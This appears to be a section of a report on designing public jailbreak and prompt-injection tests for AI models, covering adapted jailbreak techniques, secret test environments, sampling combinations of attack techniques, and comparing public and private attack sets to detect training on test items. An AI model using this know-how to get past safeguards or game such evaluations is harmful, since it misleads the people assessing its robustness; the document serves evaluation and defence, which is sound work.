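### Publishing a test without inviting developers to train on it

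A stable public test lets anyone check a claim of progress, but developers can also train on it. Timm and colleagues adapted the techniques behind published jailbreaks because they expected exact copies to work poorly, since providers patch the ones that circulate widely.

Anthropic built its browser test from 129 environments that its models never see in training, which makes the results more credible as a measure of general robustness. But because the environments are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are difficult or whether Anthropic has changed them since the last card.

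FAR.AI avoids much of this conflict by publishing the kinds of techniques it uses and testing a random sample of their combinations. An evaluator can draw a new sample from the same pool for each release, so the results remain comparable within sampling error and a developer gains little by training a model on an old sample. A developer could still train on the whole family of techniques, but that would make the model more resistant to attacks that real people use. FAR.AI encourages this and suggests generating millions of combinations to help build safeguards.

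The fresh sample also matters because FAR.AI privately shares transcripts of successful attacks with the providers. If the providers fix only the weaknesses shown in those transcripts, rerunning the old combinations would exaggerate the improvement.

Comparing results on a public set and a private set of similar attacks can reveal this kind of overfitting. Suppose one release has an ASR of 8% on both sets. If the next release's ASR is 3% on the public set but still 8% on the private set, the developer has probably trained it on the public attacks or close copies. If both rates fall to 3%, the improvement is more general. An outside evaluator should hold the private set, replace any attacks that leak, and run the set on both the old and new models.
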